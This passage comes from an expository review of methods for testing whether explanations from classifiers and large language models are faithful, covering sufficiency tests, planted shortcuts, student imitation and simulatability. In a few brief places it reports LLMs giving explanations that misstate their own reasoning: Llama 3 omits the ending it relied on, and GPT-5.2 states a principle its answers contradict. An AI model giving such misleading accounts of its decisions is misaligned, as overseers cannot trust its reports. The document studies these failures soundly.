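A document often contains more than one sufficient selection. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding all the non-overlapping ones. The method hides the word whose loss lowers the model's confidence least, and repeats this until no words are left. It then restores words in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence passes a threshold. The restored words form one sufficient subset. The method hides that subset and searches the remaining text for another.

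One beer review contained three subsets with no words in common, each enough for the model to predict a positive aroma rating. Once the search for such subsets ends, hiding all of them together is guaranteed to change the decision. The subsets together therefore come closer to a full account of the decision than a single selection does. But the search hides words by replacing them with an average word vector, so its results may partly reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input.

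*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) provides further evidence of redundancy, since two largely different selections of tokens were both nearly enough for the same model. LIME and attention were each used to select 10% of the tokens in IMDB reviews classified by a BERT model. The two methods shared only 15% of their selected tokens, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. Yet the sufficiency scores were 0.06 for LIME and 0.11 for attention, against 0.29 for random tokens (lower is better).

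Redundancy also makes tests that remove text misleading. Suppose a model predicts "negative" if a review contains either of two complaints. The prediction changes only after both are removed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that whichever complaint the tester removes first therefore looks useless. Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the new model can use the remaining complaint, just as a retrained classifier could use "liked" once "great" was hidden.

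Other evidence works only in combination. A model might predict "negative" only if a review both calls a film "predictable" and identifies it as a thriller. Carter and colleagues show that, for such a model, their method returns one subset containing all the necessary parts. A test limited to one short segment may be unable to include both pieces of evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute such difficulties to the assumption, common to heatmap methods, that each part of the input contributes independently.

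### What the retrained test can establish

The retrained test is useful for finding short text from which a classifier can still do the task. For example, fastText classified long film reviews about as well from SWIPE's 64-token segments as from the full text. Anyone who wants fastText to process less text can use those segments, whatever SWIPE itself relied on. The result applies only to fastText, and someone who wants readable evidence must also rule out encoding.

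The test can also reveal selections that are no better than chance. If the explained model's prediction depended only on the selected text, a new classifier that learned the same function of that text would be equally accurate. If the model is 90% accurate and the new classifier reaches only 65%, either the model used something outside the selection or the new classifier failed to learn the function. A low score can therefore be evidence against an explanation of an accurate model, although a high score can't confirm one. For the model that reads actors' names, a faithful selection should produce a low score.

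LIME nearly tied with random selection on 64-token segments. If the random forest classified whole reviews much more accurately than the evaluator classified these segments, it probably used text outside the selected segments. The near-tie doesn't show that LIME chose the wrong keywords, because the evaluator never received keywords outside those segments.

A third argument for the test is that it suits systems that classify from the selection. This is true of FRESH, where the classifier trained on the selections is the one in use, so its accuracy is the system's accuracy. But the system's design, rather than its accuracy, guarantees that the classifier used only the selection.

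Similarly, if SWIPE uses max pooling and encodes each segment separately, its prediction can't change when a tester keeps only the segment that gave the winning label its score. A label's score for the document is its highest score on any segment, so the winning label's score stays the same and the other labels' scores can't rise. This is true regardless of FastText's accuracy. Sum pooling gives no such guarantee, because the discarded segments may have determined which label had the highest total.

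Some self-explaining systems select text but don't classify from that text alone. Bassan and colleagues train a network to output both a prediction and a selection. During training, the network also runs on the selection with the rest of the input replaced, and is penalized if its prediction changes. A second penalty keeps the selection short. The network still makes its original prediction from the whole input, so high accuracy from a separate evaluator would not show which parts the network used.

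### Planting a clue that the model must use

Researchers can test reliance more directly if they know in advance what the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by inserting made-up words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The made-up words determined the label of each altered text, regardless of what the rest said. They used three kinds of shortcut:

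- **One word:** each class has its own marker.
- **Word in context:** the class marker counts only if another made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two made-up words appear together, and whichever comes first determines the class.

The researchers trained classifiers on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on that word alone. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing the shortcut. The protocol's second check is that classifiers trained only on the original data should perform at chance on the same texts. Together, the two results show that the classifiers trained on the mixture must be using the planted words.

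A good explanation should rank the planted words first. The table gives precision on IMDB, the share of top-ranked words that were planted. It counts the top word for the one-word shortcut and the top two for the others.

| Model and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Recurrent network, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
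| Recurrent network, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

These rows use 3,000 altered copies per text for LIME and a placeholder token as the reference input for integrated gradients. No method was best throughout. Gradient size was the best choice for BERT but found only about half of the two-word shortcuts in the recurrent network. On the Wikipedia comments, gradient size had a precision of 0.37 with the recurrent network even for a single-word shortcut, compared with 1.00 for LIME.

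Precision can also be fairly high when the second planted word is ranked far down. With BERT and the word-in-context shortcut, LIME's precision was 0.77, but a reader would have had to go through the 97 top-ranked words on average to find both planted words. Precision also depends on how many altered copies of each text LIME uses. On the Wikipedia comments, with BERT and the single-word shortcut, it rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 1.00 with 3,000. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure for each new combination of task and model. They didn't test attention.

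A retrained test would also miss incomplete selections in the case of the word-in-context shortcut. The altered texts always contain the context word, so the class marker alone reveals the label. A new classifier trained on selections containing only the marker could be right every time, even though the explained model needs both words.

Planting a clue in the data doesn't show that a model relies on it if the model can do without it. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. They found that a model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so earlier researchers were not justified in assuming that a correct explanation should highlight only the background.

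They address this by changing labels at random, which weakens the original evidence. If they flip 30% of the labels in a two-class dataset, no model can be expected to exceed 70% accuracy from the original content, so a model that does much better must be using the planted clue. In an experiment with photographs of similar bird species, they randomised the labels completely and altered the images in one class. A correct explanation would have placed nearly all of its importance in the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. SHAP, the best of the five explanation methods tested, placed only 69% there.

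These tests establish reliance on artificial clues, which are often simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds a made-up word may still miss a model's dependence on tone or on an argument spread over several sentences. But if a method misses even the made-up word, it is a poor choice for finding shortcuts in that kind of model.

### Teaching a student to imitate the model

Pruthi and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it helps a student model imitate the explained model, which they call the teacher. The student learns from documents labeled with the teacher's predictions instead of gold labels. During training, it also receives the words that an explanation method selected. At test time, it gets new documents without explanations, so an explanation can't reveal the teacher's prediction for them.

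The teacher was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDB. In one version, the student was another BERT model, and training pushed its attention toward the selected words. The table shows how often the student's predictions matched the teacher's after training on 1,000 reviews, alongside the ordinary sufficiency score computed on the teacher.

| Explanation | Student's agreement (%) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
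|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | – |
| Random words | 90.6 | 0.29 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 0.06 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 0.33 |
| DeepLift | 92.0 | 0.39 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 0.13 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 0.11 |

The label code selects the first tenth of a review if the teacher's prediction is positive and the second tenth if it is negative. It would score perfectly on a test that gives the evaluator the selections, but here it makes the student worse.

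LIME has the best sufficiency score but doesn't help this student. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME does well on sufficiency because it learns from texts with missing words, much like those used to compute the score. DeepLift has the worst sufficiency score but helps the student slightly. Across all students and tasks, the average rank correlation between the student test and the two ERASER scores was 0.39, which means the test and the scores agreed on the order of about 70% of pairs of methods, compared with 50% by chance.

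Attention explanations might have an unfair advantage when training acts on the student's attention, so Pruthi and colleagues also trained a recurrent student without attention to predict both the label and the selected words. With 4,000 reviews, its agreement with the teacher was 71.1% without explanations, 77.1% with LIME and 78.1% with attention. But random words gave 75.8% and the label code 77.4%. Most of the improvement evidently came from the additional task of predicting words, so random words are a fairer baseline here than no explanation.

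The student test is harder to game than the retrained sufficiency test, but it doesn't prove that the original model relied on the selected text. In the example with two clues, highlighting the scores would teach a student to copy the score-reading model exactly, while highlighting opinions would lead to only 86% agreement, so the test would correctly rank the scores above the opinions. But when the teacher is accurate, anything that makes the task easier to learn can improve agreement. With 600 training reviews, passages marked by people raised a student's accuracy on human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. They would probably also help a student imitate an accurate classifier, even one that ignored those passages.

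People didn't measurably benefit from the explanations. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with one of three kinds of explanation, then guessed the teacher's predictions on 20 more. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so guessing the sentiment wouldn't be enough. The workers were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's explanations, 69% after attention's and 75% after random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect.

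### How far the criteria conflict

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several ways of measuring faithfulness that aren't equivalent. One checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the document and on a reference input. Some attribution methods pass this test by construction, regardless of how they do on other tests.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of three common criteria can conflict. The criteria are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity*, which measures how far importance scores are from the changes in confidence they should predict. If an explanation gives a feature an importance of 0.15, removing that feature should lower the model's confidence by 0.15. The proof uses the same four-feature model in which sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflicted. Infidelity here is the average squared error of these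 predictions over the four features, and the table rescales the scores so that the model's full confidence is 1.

| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature but scores worst on the other two criteria. Adding a feature never lowers the model's confidence, so the conflict isn't due to erratic model behavior. The criteria conflict because infidelity is computed here by removing one feature at a time, while the other criteria are computed on pairs of features.

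The proof shows that such conflicts are possible but doesn't show that they are common. In Pruthi and colleagues' results, sufficiency and comprehensiveness put 29 of the 36 pairs of explanations in the same order. Six of the seven pairs they ordered differently were among the four explanations that did worst on both. On that dataset, the two criteria mostly rated the same methods as good, though both rated LIME differently than the student test did.

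Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful only if its claim about the model is accurate, but that faithfulness doesn't determine what the claim is, so the explanation's purpose must. Their analysis covers criteria applied by querying a fixed model, but not tests that involve retraining one.

They illustrate the choice with the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either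 listed reason.

Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one separately would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor would then appear to matter, although together they are the whole reason for the penalty.

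## Can explanations written by large language models be tested this way?

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can classify a review from a written instruction and then explain its answer in writing. A tester can still train a small evaluator on these explanations, but the score again depends only on the text and the labels, not on how the LLM reached its answer. The tester can also easily run the LLM itself on a fragment, but usually can't do masked training, because most users of a commercial LLM can only send it text and read the reply.

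An LLM can also answer from a fragment by guessing the rest. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that LLMs may keep predicting a sentiment after a tester has removed every word that expresses one. An LLM may refuse to answer if the fragment is unnatural. Its answers can differ between runs on the same input or change when a comma is removed, and asking for an explanation can affect their accuracy. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which remove or alter part of the input, are unsuitable for LLM explanations.

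That conclusion seems too strong. Repeated runs can measure random variation, and harmless edits can measure sensitivity to wording. Guessing is a bigger problem for sufficiency tests than for tests that remove the cited words. If the LLM gives the same answer without those words, this counts against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note. In a sufficiency test, getting the same answer from the cited words alone counts in the explanation's favour, even if the LLM would have given that answer to an empty input.

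### The sentence that Llama 3 left out

The simplest case is an LLM that selects words from the input. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to classify short film reviews and select the words important for the sentiment. Each review had one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. It ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives, so the ending determined which adjective described the film.

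In a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When a different ending made the day "hollow" and the film "resplendent", it selected only "resplendent". Its choice depended on the ending, but it didn't select the ending, even though it was instructed to include every word it had based the selection on. It left out the ending in more than 70% of the reviews.

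These selections encode the label in the same way as the selection in the three-bit example, because they show the adjective but not the reason for trusting it. Their STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69 for selections without encoding.

A person asked to underline the important words might also underline just the adjective, since the reader has the whole review. But a retrained evaluator would do very well with only the adjective, so you couldn't tell from its accuracy that the ending is missing. The reviews were artificial and Llama 3 is an old model, so the 70% may not apply to ordinary reviews or to current LLMs.

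### Keeping one cited factor at a time

Many LLM explanations name factors instead of quoting words. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on two tasks with 100 artificial inputs each. In one, the LLM matched a client, described by 18 facts such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages from different categories, such as profanity or a jailbreak attempt. The LLM also had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that most influenced its answer, and rank them.

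The researchers then tested each factor by itself, with three trials per edit:

- **Necessity:** change only this factor and count how often the answer changes. For a client, they replaced the fact with a very different one. For a prompt, they deleted the risky passage.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only this factor and count how often the answer stays the same. For a client, they replaced the other 17 facts with "[UNKNOWN]" but kept the list of advisors. For a prompt, they deleted the other risky passages but kept the harmless request.

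| | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk rating, necessity | Risk rating, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between stated order and measured scores | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Answers where an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

With three factors and no ties, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.5. The average agreement is therefore positive but weak. One ranking can't match both criteria well, because for the advisor task the two orders correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35.

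The figures for uncited factors make the explanations look worse than they are. On the advisor task, the comparison is between the best of 15 uncited factors and the worst of three cited ones. With only three trials per factor, at least one of the 15 will often score well by chance. Pawar and colleagues also compared the three cited factors with the three highest-scoring uncited ones. The average necessity score was 0.584 for the cited factors and 0.561 for the uncited ones, and the sufficiency scores differed by only 0.003. Three factors chosen at random would be unlikely to match the best three of the rest. The figures for risk ratings are lower partly because a prompt contained at most four risky passages, so there were few alternatives.

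The sufficiency scores don't show whether the whole explanation is sufficient, because the researchers never kept the three cited factors together, and factors can be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone. The experiment also lacks a control in which all 18 facts are unknown. The LLM would still have to name an advisor in that case, and it may tend to name a particular one. *ICE* (2026) similarly criticises the ERASER scores for lacking random baselines and significance tests.

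In another control, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with a different one from the same category. The risk rating changed in about 31% of trials, whatever the passage's rank. Replacing the top-ranked passage with one from a contrasting category changed the rating in 71%. Much of the apparent effect of a category may therefore come from the wording or severity of a particular passage. Repeating the query also changed about 24% of the ranked positions in the explanations, even with a fixed list of factors.

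Four of the eight "models" in the averages are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings. More reasoning improved its choice of factors. On the advisor task, the share of answers in which an uncited factor scored higher on sufficiency than a cited one fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. For risk ratings, it fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

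*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar design to the sentences of an LLM's written reasoning, but treats low sufficiency as the good result, because no single step should be enough to recover the answer if each step builds on the last. OpenAI's o4-mini came close to this on five of six tasks, where removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time and a single step recovered it at most 2% of the time. In one sentiment example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, any of which was enough to recover the answer, and none was necessary. The paper calls such reasoning decorative, but a review with five separate complaints would produce the same pattern even if the model had used all five.

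### Letting the model fill in the rest

Free text poses a further problem, because a tester can't hide "everything else" when the explanation isn't part of the input. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, solve this by asking which other inputs could have had the same explanation. For a selection, these are the inputs that contain the selected words. For free text, the LLM has to write them. The measure, called SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

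1. Give the LLM an input *x* and record its output.
2. Ask it to explain that output.
3. Give it the explanation and ask it to write alternative inputs that fit.
4. Run the original task on each alternative input.
5. Compare the outputs with the original output, as probability distributions.

An explanation *e* is sufficient if

p(*Y* | *x*) = average of p(*Y* | *x*′) over the inputs *x*′ that fit *e*

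In an invented example, an LLM gives the earlier film review a 90% probability of being negative and explains that the plot is dull. It then writes 20 new reviews of films with dull plots. If it gives the new reviews an average probability of 88%, the explanation is almost sufficient. If the average is 60%, something else in the original review, such as the flat jokes, probably contributed to the 90% prediction.

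The result depends on which alternative inputs the tester uses. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the output varies among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. For example, a dull plot may be enough to predict a negative review from a harsh critic but not from a generous one. A claim of sufficiency must therefore specify the distribution. SCSuff uses the LLM's own distribution over possible inputs, which also avoids unnatural, heavily masked text.

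This choice favours the LLM, because it can fill in assumptions that the explanation leaves out. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that its explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy or how uncertain the output was. An earlier version, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. SCSuff agreed with other tests where those tests could check for a particular influence, such as a planted hint. The LLM's internal vectors helped predict which explanations would score very high or very low.

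*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a strong effect of model size using a different test. The LLM explains its answer by rewriting the input in a way that should change the answer, and the test measures how often the answer does change. This success rate had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The two results are compatible, because larger models may be better at writing an input that changes their answer without being better at stating everything that led to the original answer.

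A low SCSuff score may mean that the explanation left something out, or that the LLM wrote alternatives that don't fit the explanation. A high score may mean only that the explanation reveals the answer. If the explanation is "this review is negative", the LLM will write negative reviews and classify them as negative, so the explanation is sufficient by the definition above.

### Explanations that restate the answer

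Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to give an explanation no credit for restating the answer. One of their datasets, StrategyQA, consists of true-or-false questions. To explain why Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation lists facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. An explanation that consists of "The answer is True" would be more useful to an evaluator but tells a reader nothing new. RORA (robust free-text rationale evaluation) corrects for this in four steps:

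1. Train a small classifier, such as fastText, to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A small classifier can learn giveaway words but probably not the reasoning.
2. Have a language model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, while the gold label stays the same. "The answer is True" may then become "The answer is False" for a question whose correct answer is still "true".
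3. Train an evaluator on the question and all versions of the explanation, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not in another.
4. Train a second evaluator on the question alone.

The score is the average gain in log-probability:

RORA = average of [ln p(label | question, explanation) − ln p(label | question)]

The table compares RORA with the same score without the correction.

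| Explanation | RORA | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| The facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| The question reworded as a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.673 |

With two equally likely labels, the highest possible gain is ln 2, or 0.693, so the uncorrected evaluator is taking the answer directly from the explanation. RORA removes nearly all of this advantage. But the remaining gain for the facts is only 0.115, which is like raising the probability of the right label from 50% to 56%. With DeBERTa, a stronger evaluator, the gain was 0.381, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 73%. The score therefore also depends on how well the evaluator can combine the facts.

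RORA ranked explanations from four LLMs in the same order as human raters did, with GPT-4 first. The uncorrected score gave the same order, so the ranking is little evidence that the correction helps. The results for individual explanations are more convincing. RORA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier score meant to measure the new information in an explanation.

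Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is factually correct. It doesn't test faithfulness either, because it uses gold labels and never runs the LLM that wrote the explanation. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) also focuses on the correct answer, defining sufficiency as an explanation's ability to justify it.

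*READER* (2026) handles leaked answers more simply than RORA. It presents a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives reasons for its verdict. To test the reasons, the researchers had a BERT encoder predict the verdict from them, first as written and then with the words "AI" and "HUMAN" removed. The verdict remained highly predictable. The researchers infer that the reasons contain other evidence for the verdict, but a phrase such as "machine-written" would remain in the text and still reveal the verdict. RORA's first step might catch such a phrase because it looks for any word that predicts the label.

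Passing one model's partial reasoning to another raises the same problem, because the reasoning may already contain the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) excludes such cases when it measures how useful the reasoning is. It finds them with text patterns for mathematics and with a language model as judge for science and law-school admission questions. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the first passage that reveals the answer. For problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it looks for the correct number standing alone in the text, which could also flag an intermediate result that happens to be the same number. For logic puzzles, it also records when each part of the solution first appears. These methods suit tasks with a definite final answer better than they suit reviews, where a phrase such as "a complete waste of time" both states the verdict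 and gives evidence for it.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A test can avoid the problem of leaked answers by asking about a different input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an LLM's explanation of one answer helps other LLMs predict the first LLM's answer to a similar question. This resembles the earlier test in which a student model learned to imitate a teacher, but the predictors need no training.

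They tested 18 LLMs, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets, and in most of these the two questions differed in at most two facts, such as the patient's age. Five predictor models received the first question, the LLM's answer to it and the second question. They predicted the LLM's second answer once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

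normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The LLMs scored between 11% and 37%, so explanations from all of them helped on average.

This is consistent with the finding that LLM explanations are generally insufficient. Suppose an LLM diagnoses heart disease and explains that the patient is over 60 and has chest pain. These facts may be sufficient for the diagnosis, but they don't show how the LLM would diagnose a 50-year-old with the same pain. "Age mattered most" is insufficient because it doesn't give the age, but a predictor can infer from it that the answer may change for a younger patient. An explanation gains nothing by restating the first answer, because the predictors receive that answer in both conditions.

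The gain is only partly evidence that an LLM can report how it decides. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Explanations from a model with no access to the first one's workings therefore provided about nine tenths of the gain, perhaps because different LLMs weigh the facts in similar ways. A model's own explanations kept a small advantage in all five model families, which suggests some self-knowledge.

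Explanations can also mislead. For each of the ten models with published figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car go straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. The average gain was only 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes diagnoses.

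Random variation limits this test too, since even a perfect explanation can't predict an answer that changes from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by running them repeatedly and assuming a predictor that always picks the most likely answer. The highest achievable gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but they were 46% and 38% of the respective limits.
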